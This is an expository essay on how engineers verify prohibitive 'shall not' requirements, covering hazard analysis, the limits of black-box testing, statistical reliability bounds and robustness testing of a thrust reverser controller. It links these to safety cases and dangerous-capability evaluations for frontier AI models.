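# Verifying "shall not" requirements in safety engineering and ruling out dangerous AI capabilities

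## Requirements, verification and capability assessment: the background

Verification means checking a product against its requirements. Most requirements state what the product must do, such as a brake stopping a vehicle within a set distance. Safety engineers also deal with requirements that state what it must not do. A chemical plant must not release toxic gas, and a thrust reverser, which helps an airliner slow down after landing, must not open in flight. Developers of advanced AI models face a related task when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Engineers have decades of experience with forbidden behaviour in machines. The assessment of AI models is much newer and has borrowed some of its concepts, above all the safety case, from safety engineering.

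### Requirements and hazards

A requirement states a condition that a product must satisfy, and engineers mark it with the word "shall". NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for systems engineers, uses "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts or declarations of purpose, and "should" for goals. A product requirement begins with "The product shall", followed by what the product must do or be, such as withstand a certain load, have a certain mass or operate at a certain power level. It leaves open how the designers achieve this. For example, "The bridge shall carry forty tonnes" is a requirement, but specifying that it shall consist of steel girders is usually a design decision, even though it is worded as a requirement.

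Another item on the checklist is whether anyone could verify the requirement. Words such as "safe", "easy" and "robust" fail this test because two honest people can look at the same product and disagree about whether they apply. According to the checklist, writers should also state requirements positively and avoid "shall not". Safety engineers often find this advice hard to follow because of where their requirements come from.

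Many "shall not" requirements come from hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could do harm. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which John Thomas sets out step by step in a chapter of the *STPA Handbook*. The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as deaths, a destroyed vehicle or a failed mission. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Thomas uses a nuclear power plant to explain why the method separates hazards from losses. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the next city is. Engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the city, but they can control the release, so the analyst treats the release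 as the hazard and the deaths as the loss.

The analyst derives a requirement by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft come closer to each other than the minimum separation, the requirement is that they keep the minimum separation. This requirement is stated positively, but others are prohibitions, as in an example from *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013). There the loss is death, illness or injury from toxic chemicals, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the requirement is that toxic chemicals must not be released.

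The analyst then refines these broad statements. For example, one hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Too little braking after landing can cause this, so the aircraft must decelerate at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds. Braking during takeoff can also cause it if the aircraft has passed V1, the speed beyond which the crew must go through with the takeoff, so a second requirement is that the aircraft must not decelerate after V1.

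At the most detailed level, the analyst looks at individual commands, whether from a pilot or a computer. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, because it is given at all, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. Each of these faults has its own form of requirement. When giving the command is itself the fault, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) uses the form "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E", where CMD Y is the command and E the circumstances. Hazard analysis therefore regularly produces "shall not" requirements, whatever the style guides recommend.

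### Verification and validation

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issues standards for electrical and electronic equipment, defines verification in its vocabulary as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. Validation means confirming that the product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

The definitions of verification and validation look nearly alike. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on how the standards use these words, separates them with an example. A company that sells a box verifies it by confirming that it performs its task in general, under the stated constraints. A customer who wants to build the box into a larger system then validates it by checking that it will perform the task under the conditions of that system.

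Engineers use "validation" and "verification" in different ways. Many reserve "validation" for the earlier question of whether the written specification captures what people need, and "verification" for whether the software fulfils the specification. In IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, validation means showing that the safety-related system meets its safety requirements specification, which is close to what others would call verification. The chapter also points out that neither word covers the case where software fulfils its specification but behaves badly in a situation that nobody considered when writing the specification.

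Engineers usually verify a requirement by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. NASA lists these four methods in *SWE-192*, a rule for its software projects with accompanying guidance. An electric kettle can illustrate all four.

- **Test:** the engineer runs the product under specified conditions and records the results. Someone pours a litre of cold water into the kettle and times how long it takes to boil.
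- **Demonstration:** the engineer operates the product and watches it do what the requirement demands, usually without measuring anything. Someone switches the kettle on and sees it switch itself off when the water boils.
- **Analysis:** the engineer reasons from the design, the code or a model of the product instead of from observed runs. Someone divides the kettle's power by the mains voltage and concludes that it will not draw more current than the socket can supply.
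- **Inspection:** the engineer examines the product without operating it. Someone looks for the line that marks the maximum filling level.

There is no sharp line between a test and a demonstration, and a single requirement may call for several methods. For some requirements, an organisation prescribes the method. Under SWE-192, a NASA project manager must verify by test every software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or a means of mitigating it. The guidance calls for tests under abnormal as well as normal conditions. This rule is awkward for a requirement that forbids something, since a test in which the forbidden event does not occur is weak evidence about conditions that nobody tried.

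### A thrust reverser that shall not deploy in flight

A thrust reverser directs part of a jet engine's air or exhaust forwards to brake the aircraft. Most reversers are for use only on the ground, after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. To be useful there, a reverser has to act quickly and produce a lot of reverse thrust, according to *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024), guidance to manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. The same speed and force make the device dangerous in the air. Deployment in flight can be catastrophic because the redirected air can disrupt the flow over the wing, which then loses lift so abruptly that the crew cannot keep control.

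The standard case is Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767 that left Bangkok for Vienna on 26 May 1991. About 15 minutes after takeoff, the thrust reverser on the left engine deployed without any command from the crew. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*. More recently, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) required repeated inspections of certain Boeing aircraft after a report that a reverser on an MD-11F freighter had deployed in flight at low altitude, also without a command.

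The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes two options that current American rules give the manufacturer of a large aircraft whose thrust reversers are meant only for use on the ground. The manufacturer can show that the aircraft can fly on and land safely during and after any thrust reversal in flight. Or it can assume that the aircraft would not survive, and show that the reverser system satisfies the general rule for catastrophic failures, those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Under that rule, a catastrophic failure must not result from any single failure and must be "extremely improbable", which means that it is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. Under the guidance on reversers, a manufacturer can base certification on reliability alone if the probability of an unwanted reversal is below one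 in a billion per flight hour.

A manufacturer that chooses the second route has in effect accepted the requirement that the thrust reverser shall not deploy in flight. This requirement has several features that a safety engineer would want. The forbidden event is easy to describe, the conditions are clear (in flight, not on the ground), and the manufacturer has drawings of every valve, lock and wire that could contribute to the event. There is also an opposing requirement, that the same reverser open promptly when the wheels are on the runway.

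### Safety cases

In several industries, manufacturers or operators put such evidence into a safety case for someone else to judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Its users now include the rail, defence, petrochemical, healthcare and car industries. A safety case is meant to last from the system's early development to its decommissioning, and its owners revise it when the system or its surroundings change.

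*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls the basic parts of a safety case claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, is too broad to check directly, so the case's writers divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to bear on it. The evidence can be a measurement, a mathematical proof, an expert's opinion or a record of how the developers worked. The arguments explain why the evidence supports each claim. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

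For a thrust reverser, the narrower claims might concern the hydraulic supply, the electrical wiring, the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, and the maintenance of all of these. Some of the evidence would come from tests and a good deal from analysis. Unlike a collection of test reports, a safety case lets a sceptical reader see which evidence supports which part of the conclusion.

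### Frontier AI models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and other data without a complete list of what they will be able to do, and discover many of their capabilities afterwards by trying them out. Many people then use the models for their own purposes, so the "given use" in a safety case is much wider than for a valve or a brake.

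A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or somebody using it, cause severe harm. A dangerous capability evaluation is an attempt to measure one such ability. The evaluators give the model tasks that require the ability, or a harmless stand-in for it, and score the results. For computer attacks they often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. Goemans and colleagues mention fully automatic evaluations, automatic evaluations supervised by a person, and uplift experiments, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. In each case the score has to be compared with a baseline, such as the performance of a human beginner.

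Whether a score matters depends on the capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or stricter limits on its use. Crossing a threshold does not by itself require the developer to withdraw the model. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), treats systems past the threshold as unsafe unless higher standards of safety and security are met. It leaves open where the thresholds should lie and refers to a 2024 agreement in Seoul between governments to work on them together.

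A safety case combines evaluations and thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches what an early one might look like for a model of that period. The sketched case focuses on catastrophic risks that certain dangerous capabilities would make possible, and offers evidence that the model does not cross a set of red lines.

### A model that cannot help a novice attack critical infrastructure

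Goemans and colleagues work out one such claim in detail for cyberattacks. They begin with risk models, which briefly describe how harm could occur by naming an attacker, a means of doing harm and a target. In their leading example, a person without technical expertise finds and exploits software weaknesses to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply. The AI model would provide "uplift" by making this novice as effective as an attacker at the next skill level, whom they call a cybersecurity apprentice.

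The developer claims that the model cannot do this, even if every safeguard around it were absent. It is therefore not enough that the developer would notice and close the account, or that the model refuses when a novice asks for help, since a model that refuses may still be able to help.

The claim about the model is harder to define precisely than the requirement for the reverser. The reverser either deploys or stays shut, whereas a model can help to different degrees, and the people who ask for help differ in skill, patience and equipment. The requirement also concerns what a device will do under stated conditions, while the claim concerns what a model could do for anyone who tried to use it in this way. Still, the manufacturer and the developer must both explain to their regulators, their customers and the public what could count as evidence that something will not, or cannot, happen.

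## What a "shall not" requirement says, and what testing can show about it

A kettle can break a requirement by lacking a behaviour it should have, such as boiling water, or by having one it should not, such as switching itself on. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) build a theory of testing on this distinction in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*. They ask what a tester who can operate a system and see what it does, but cannot look inside it, could prove about each kind of requirement.

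### Obligations and prohibitions

Torabi Dashti and Basin describe a system by the set of behaviours it can exhibit. An obligation requires a system to have certain behaviours, so adding further behaviours cannot violate it. Their example is a database that must let its users commit transactions (permanently save a group of changes). If the developers add an option to review transactions, the database still meets the obligation. A prohibition requires a system to lack certain behaviours, so removing behaviours cannot violate it. A database that must not commit malformed transactions would still comply if the developers removed the option to commit transactions.

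The notation S ⊆ S′ means that system S′ has every behaviour of system S. A requirement is an obligation if S′ satisfies it whenever S satisfies it and S ⊆ S′. It is a prohibition if S′ satisfies it whenever S satisfies it and S′ ⊆ S.

A toy version of the thrust reverser illustrates the definitions. Its controller receives one of two inputs, "ground" or "air", and gives one of two outputs, "open" or "shut". A behaviour is an input paired with an output, so there are four possible behaviours, and a system is any collection of them. If the collection contains both (air, shut) and (air, open), the reverser usually stays shut in the air but sometimes opens, perhaps because of a loose wire. Suppose the obligation is that the system contains (ground, open), and the prohibition is that it does not contain (air, open).

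| System | Behaviours | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (ground, open), (air, shut) | satisfied | satisfied |
| B | (ground, open), (air, shut), (air, open) | satisfied | broken |
| C | (air, shut) | broken | satisfied |
| D | none | broken | satisfied |
| E | all four | satisfied | broken |

System B is system A with one more behaviour, which breaks the prohibition but doesn't affect the obligation. System C is system A with one behaviour removed, which breaks the obligation but not the prohibition. System D never does anything, so it satisfies every prohibition that any system could satisfy. Similarly, a reverser that a mechanic has welded shut will never deploy in flight, but it is useless, which is why prohibitions usually come with obligations.

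Torabi Dashti and Basin call a requirement trivial if all systems satisfy it or none do. No nontrivial requirement is both an obligation and a prohibition. Suppose a requirement is both, and some system satisfies it. Adding behaviours to a system cannot break an obligation, so a system that can do everything also satisfies the requirement. Removing behaviours cannot break a prohibition, and removing behaviours from the system that can do everything can produce any other system, so every system satisfies the requirement.

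Many practical requirements combine an obligation with a prohibition. "The reverser shall open when the crew selects it on the ground" is worded as an obligation, but the airline also wants the controller to lack the behaviour (ground, shut), since no airline would accept a reverser that opened on only one landing in a hundred. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) advises against the phrase "be able to" in requirements, partly for this reason. Its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) says someone could argue that a system that succeeded once in 100 tests is "able to" do the task, though the customer would probably disagree.

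### What a tester can prove

Suppose a tester runs the toy controller a thousand times with each input and sees only (ground, open) and (air, shut). These observations fit system A, but they also fit system B, if the loose wire happened to make contact every time, and system E, which can do everything. The tester knows that the system has the behaviours observed but cannot be certain that it lacks any others, because the tests may have missed some.

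Torabi Dashti and Basin turn this into a general argument. A system that can do everything could have produced any observations a tester makes, so any conclusion that follows from the observations alone must also hold for that system. But that system breaks every non-trivial prohibition. Removing behaviours from it can produce any other system, and removing behaviours cannot break a prohibition. If it satisfied a prohibition, every other system would too, and the prohibition would be trivial. So no set of observations can prove that a system satisfies a non-trivial prohibition.

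Proving that a system breaks a prohibition is much easier. Seeing (air, open) once is enough, because every system that could have produced this observation has the forbidden behaviour. Some violations take more than one observation to prove. If the rule is that a system gives only one output for each input, the tester has to see two different outputs for the same input. Showing that a curve is not a circle may take four points, because a circle passes through any three points that do not lie on a line.

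The reverse is true of obligations. Suppose a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives a random answer when shaken, must be able to answer "ask again later". Seeing that answer once verifies the requirement, but shaking the ball a thousand times without seeing it does not refute the requirement, since the answer could come up next time.

These results refine a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence. His reason was practical, because programs have too many possible inputs, often infinitely many, for anyone to try them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin's argument does not depend on the number of inputs and would hold even for a tester who could run infinitely many tests. They also restrict the remark to bugs that consist of forbidden behaviour. When the bug is a missing feature, a test can show that the bug is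 absent by making the feature work, but no test can show that it is present. Fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, is therefore poor at revealing that the developers forgot to build a feature.

This limit on proof has no bearing on how probable a hidden behaviour is. It applies equally to a loose wire that fails every week and one that fails once a century, as long as neither fails during the test, but engineers care a great deal about the difference.

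### Violations that appear in finite time

Tests could refute any prohibition if testers could watch a system forever, but real tests end, and some violations never become visible however long the test runs. Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation of it becomes visible within a finite time. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in the 1970s for requirements that something bad never happens, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a mathematical account of it in 1985.

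Torabi Dashti and Basin use a formal definition in which a run of a system is an endless sequence of events. A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The reverser shall not deploy in flight" is a safety property because shutting the reverser again does not undo the deployment. The term is broader than the everyday meaning of safety, so "the printer shall not print a blank page" is also a safety property.

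The counterpart is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. An example is "After touchdown the reverser shall eventually open." No test that ends can refute this requirement, because the reverser could still open after the test stops. The requirement is still a prohibition in Torabi Dashti and Basin's sense, because it forbids runs in which the reverser stays shut forever. Engineers can turn it into a safety property by setting a time limit. If the reverser must open within, say, two seconds, a stopwatch can show a violation.

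Among requirements that restrict individual runs, safety properties are exactly those that a finite test can refute. No finite test can verify a safety property unless the property is trivial.

### The advice to avoid "not"

If tests cannot verify prohibitions, one response is to avoid writing them. NASA's checklist recommends positive wording, and INCOSE has a rule against the word "not", on the grounds that it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. The list of things a system should not do is also endless, so no specification could include them all.

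Torabi Dashti and Basin reply, in effect, that a requirement's wording does not determine whether it is a prohibition or an obligation. "The system may not produce two different outputs for the same input" and "The system may produce at most one output for each input" describe the same prohibition, although only the first contains "not". Conversely, a requirement that forbids a system from being completely inactive is an obligation, because adding behaviours cannot violate it.

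Some "shall not" sentences are neither obligations nor prohibitions. For example, a clinic's computer might turn each patient's name into a code, under the requirement that nobody shall be able to tell from a code alone whose it is. If the computer can produce only code 7, and only for one patient, it violates the requirement because the code identifies that patient. If a second patient also gets code 7, the computer meets the requirement, but if a third patient is then added with code 8, it violates the requirement again. A tester who has seen only one patient with code 8 cannot rule out that the computer would give the same code to somebody else. Torabi Dashti and Basin use a version of this example to show that, for some requirements, tests cannot demonstrate that any system violates them.

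INCOSE's examples of improved requirements suggest why its advice can still be useful. It replaces "The system shall not fail" with a requirement that the system be available at least 95% of the time, or with a minimum average operating time between failures. These are new and weaker requirements, since a system that is out of order for one hour in twenty can meet the 95% figure. INCOSE replaces "shall not contain mercury" with a requirement that limits the exposure of people near the system to 0.025 milligrams of mercury per cubic metre over eight hours. This is still a prohibition, even without the word "not", because lowering the exposure cannot violate it. It improves on the original by giving a number to compare with a measurement.

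A writer can also replace a prohibition with design features that an inspector can check, such as an extra lock on the reverser. The writer then must argue that the lock prevents the prohibited behaviour, and somebody has to remember why the lock is there.

INCOSE allows exceptions to its rule when the "not" can be verified unambiguously. "The system shall not be red" is acceptable if a standard defines which shades count as red, because someone can then look at the finished product and decide. "The thrust reverser shall not deploy in flight" does not qualify if testing is the only method available, but leaving it out of the specification would not remove the hazard.

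Prohibitions do need careful wording. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-critical software, safety requirements specify the absence of dangerous behaviour and have to be precise about its boundaries. The chapter gives the example that a door shall not be shut after the horse has bolted. If there are two doors, the requirement does not make clear which one it concerns. It also leaves open whether the horse has bolted as soon as it starts to run or only when it is disappearing over the horizon. A reverser raises similar questions. An aircraft that has touched down on one wheel, or has bounced back into the air, is not clearly in flight or on the ground, and engineers have to decide what the controller should do then.

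### Testing every case

Some systems, however, are small enough to test completely. The toy controller has two inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, two tests show everything it can do, and the tester can verify the prohibition. The same reasoning applies to a chip that multiplies two eight-bit numbers, because a computer can try all 65,536 possible pairs in less than a second.

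Torabi Dashti and Basin accept that such extra knowledge makes more requirements testable, but they question where it comes from. Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. This is itself a prohibition, since it forbids a second output for the same input, so a tester who only operates the system cannot verify it. Either someone has to examine the wiring or source code, or the tester has to report the results along with the untested assumption that the system is deterministic. The tester also needs to know that the list of inputs is complete. A controller that reacts to temperature, or to how long it has been on, has inputs that two tests do not vary.

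Testers often rely on determinism without mentioning it. A programmer who runs a program once on an empty list and sees the right answer concludes that it handles empty lists correctly. Torabi Dashti and Basin compare a coffee machine with a slot machine. Someone who puts in a coin and gets nothing can fairly conclude that the coffee machine is faulty, but not the slot machine, because people expect only the coffee machine to be deterministic.

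Many systems are not deterministic, or are hard to prove deterministic. Hardware with random failures is not deterministic, and neither is a system whose surroundings include people. A concurrent program, which runs several processes at once, can behave differently depending on the order in which the operating system runs them. Checking that the order never affects the result is difficult even with the source code. A weaker assumption for such systems is that repeating a test some fixed number of times will produce every output the system can give. This might hold if the system makes its internal choices as if by tossing a fair coin, but that also needs evidence from outside the tests.

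Even if a program is deterministic, there are soon too many cases to test. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. If the program also remembers earlier inputs, the tester has to try sequences of inputs.

Engineers in other fields rarely have to test every case, because they can generalise from a few. If a bridge has carried forty tonnes, it will normally carry thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this does not work for software, because a small change in a digital system's input can produce a completely different output. Success on one input therefore does not imply success on a similar one. Software failures come from particular, often obscure, combinations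 of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress such as weight.

### The bound from failure-free tests

Testers can make progress by weakening "never" to "rarely". Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory does not cover requirements about probabilities, such as a rule that slot machines must pay out 95% of the money they take in, but they note that tests can refute such requirements with a controllable margin of error. The simplest case is a series of tests in which the forbidden event never occurs.

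Let p be the probability that the event occurs in a single test. Assume that p is the same in every test and that the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. The probability of getting through one test without the event is 1 − p, and the probability of getting through n tests without it is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p makes a clean series very unlikely. To find the 95% bound, one looks for the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

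(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true probability were above 1%, at least 95 out of 100 such series would contain a failure. The true probability may be far lower than 1%, or even zero, but the bound still allows for many failures. If an airline makes 1,000 flights a day, a 1% chance of deployment per flight would mean ten deployments a day.

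Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same failure rate takes only about 50% more tests, because the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.6/n. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If the forbidden event occurs once during the series, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

If the target is one failure in a billion hours and each hour of operation counts as one test, setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand systems running side by side.

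### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini show that targets of this size are reasonable. If a critical system on an airliner fails once in a billion hours, there is about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so it would be hard to justify a much weaker target for each. Some targets are even stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

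In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another paper from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A tester with one copy of the system would have to wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

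Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs, because testing time depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of hours. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, about 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month. Digital flight control systems receive at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them. Systems that receive inputs less often also tend to do more work on each one, so a tenth of a second is optimistic for them.

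Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults, but reaching high reliability can still require impractically long testing. In data that Butler and Finelli analysed for one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to find and remove 23 faults to reach the target reliability, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

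Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Their explanation is that the faults which cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are rare and hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so testers have to run the program for a long time again to be confident that a repair has done no harm.

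Separate teams can also write several versions of a program, with a vote among the versions deciding the output. If their failures are independent, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli do not accept the assumption of independence, because they find the informal arguments for it too weak to rely on and experiments cannot confirm it at such low failure rates.

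Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software, whether it has one version or several. Littlewood and Strigini also consider less formal evidence, such as a record of good engineering practice. They expect that combining kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. In their view, no method available in 1993 could validate such a claim for a system that relied on complex software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that people can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

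These conclusions have influenced how engineers use test statistics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. *The Use of Formal Methods* cites both 1993 papers and explains that requirements on software mostly concern how developers produce it, because nobody can measure whether the finished software is reliable enough. However, no one has reliably shown that a good process causes a good product.

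The basic arithmetic has not changed since 1993. Cheaper computers let testers run many more copies of a program, which helps if the program can run in a simulation. But each copy needs a realistic simulated environment, and a person or an automated check has to judge whether each output was correct.

### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound uses only the test results, but engineers usually know more about a system than that. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on other evidence, and then update it using the test results.

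Suppose first that the engineer has no relevant knowledge and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m tests will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean tests, the chance of another 300 is therefore about one half. Any long clean record gives about the same odds of another of equal length, which is far from a guarantee for the life of a fleet. There is a 95% probability that p lies between zero and about 3/(n + 1), almost the same range as before.

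A more informative prior can make a large difference. Imagine that engineers have examined a program thoroughly and are 90% confident that it has no fault that could cause the forbidden event. They think that if there is a fault, it will show up on average once in 1,000 tests. They run 3,000 tests and see no failure. A fault of that kind would have stayed hidden with a probability of only about 5%. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to

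(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0055,

or roughly half a percent.

But the result depends on the kind of fault the engineers had in mind. If the fault would show up only once in a billion tests, 3,000 tests would almost certainly miss it, and the probability of a fault would remain practically unchanged at 10%. Testing is good at removing doubts about common failures, but confidence about very rare ones has to come from the evidence behind the prior, such as an analysis of the design. A sceptical regulator will want to examine that evidence directly.

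### Inputs that an opponent chooses

The 3/n bound and its Bayesian versions depend on how the tester selects the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in use. If the tests are mostly easy cases and real use is mostly difficult ones, the bound will be too low. Reliability also depends on how people use a program, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and unreliable at another. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

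For a thrust reverser, testers can at least try to meet this condition, because airlines keep records of flights and nobody chooses the weather or the runway to make the reverser open. The condition fails when someone is looking for an input that causes the forbidden behaviour.

Suppose the technicians who made a keypad lock with a six-digit code left in a second code, known only to them, that opens every lock of that model. A tester who tries 300 random codes has about a 0.03% chance of hitting the hidden one. The tester will almost certainly see no failure and report, correctly, that a random wrong code opens the lock less than 1% of the time; the true figure is one in a million. But a burglar who has learned the hidden code from a technician can open the lock every time, and other burglars can try one code after another until the door opens.

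The bound applies only to codes chosen at random, which is not how the burglar chooses them. A determined opponent also learns from each attempt, so the attempts are not independent. The same problem arises when evaluators apply the bound to an AI model, whose users write their own prompts and can keep trying. To find out whether such an opponent would succeed, a tester has to search for the failure as the opponent would.

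## Robustness testing and fault injection: trying to provoke the forbidden behaviour

Testers who cannot prove that a thrust reverser will never deploy in flight can still try to make it deploy. They can feed its controller false or absurd inputs, interrupt its power or break one of its parts. A single deployment shows that the system violates the requirement. If the reverser stays shut, that is some evidence that the system meets the requirement, but its strength depends on how well the testers chose the inputs and faults.

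Robustness testing checks whether a system misbehaves under invalid, extreme or abnormal inputs and conditions. Fault injection deliberately introduces faults into a system to see how it responds. The two overlap, since a corrupted message is an abnormal input for the computer that receives it and the result of a fault elsewhere.

### Normal-range and robustness tests in avionics

Aviation authorities judge aircraft software largely by DO-178C, a document from December 2011. It has one section on normal-range test cases and another on robustness test cases, as the table of contents in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows. Normal-range tests check that the software does its job with the inputs its designers expected, while robustness tests check how it responds to any other inputs.

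*Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a report for the US Navy, explains how testers choose test values. They divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, sets of values that the program should treat alike, so one value can represent its whole class. Suppose a controller accepts wheel speeds from 0 to 200 knots. A normal-range test might use 90 knots and the boundary values 0 and 200. A robustness test might use −40 and 900, one from each class of invalid values.

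This saves many tests, but only if the program treats all the values in a class alike. Cantone suggests grouping inputs that send the program along the same path through its code. Even then, one value in a class can behave differently from the rest. For example, a program that divides a number by the wheel speed minus 70 follows the same path at every speed, but fails at exactly 70 knots.

Invalid values are only one item on DO-178C's list of abnormal conditions. The others are:

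- **Abnormal start-up:** the system starts in a situation for which nobody intended it to start, such as in mid-flight.
- **Bad incoming data:** testers work out how data from other systems could go wrong, especially long digital messages, and send such data.
- **Loops that run too often:** where the program calculates how many times to repeat a step, testers try to make it calculate an impossible number.
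- **Timing overruns:** control programs often repeat their work in fixed time slots, called frames. Testers make the work take longer than the frame and check that the protection against this responds correctly.
- **Overflow:** testers try to make filters, timers and similar functions produce numbers too large for the computer to store.
- **Illegal state transitions:** testers try to push the software from one state into another when the requirements do not allow that step.

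The software does not have to work normally in these conditions. NASA's definition of robustness testing also accepts safe operation or "degrading gracefully", which means losing some functions in an orderly way. *Robustness Tests Checklist Example*, a short list for software testers, even allows tests under extreme conditions to fail, because their purpose is to find the system's limits. That is reasonable for most functions of a reverser controller, which may reject commands, warn the crew or switch itself off, as long as it does not open the reverser in the air.

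People who write tests tend to think of the same problems as the people who wrote the software. An FAA report on airborne hardware therefore recommends having a computer generate many random test cases, within set constraints, to remove human bias. The report combines these tests with assertions, checks built into the design that flag any violation of a requirement.

### Five tests for the thrust reverser

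An aircraft's controller might open the thrust reverser when the crew has pulled a lever and the landing gear sensors report that the aircraft is on the ground. Testers connect the real controller to a rig that simulates the rest of the aircraft. NASA's *SWE-134* lists design rules for safety-critical software, and testers could turn several of them into tests of whether the controller responds correctly when something goes wrong.

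1. **Invalid input.** During a simulated cruise with the lever pulled, the height sensor reports minus 500 feet. The controller has to recognise the value as impossible and must not conclude that the aircraft has landed.
2. **Abnormal start-up.** The testers cut the controller's power in cruise and restore it a second later, again with the lever pulled. Sensors can give wrong values for a moment after they start. The software has to start in a known safe state, with the reverser locked, and stay there until the readings have settled.
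3. **Bad incoming data.** The testers freeze the message from the landing gear at its last value before takeoff, which was "ground". Each copy of the message is perfectly well formed, so a check for garbled data will not catch it. The controller has to notice that the message is out of date.
4. **Timing overrun.** The aircraft touches down, bounces and is briefly airborne again. At that moment the testers overload the processor, so that it misses its deadline and still has "ground" in its memory. The protection has to act before the reverser can open.
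5. **Illegal transition.** The testers send the command to open the reverser before the software has completed the steps that should come first. The software has to reject a command that arrives out of sequence.

After each test, the testers should simulate an ordinary landing and check that the reverser opens. Otherwise a controller that had stopped working would pass all five tests. NASA similarly distinguishes commands that "must work" when needed from those that "must not work" in the wrong state.

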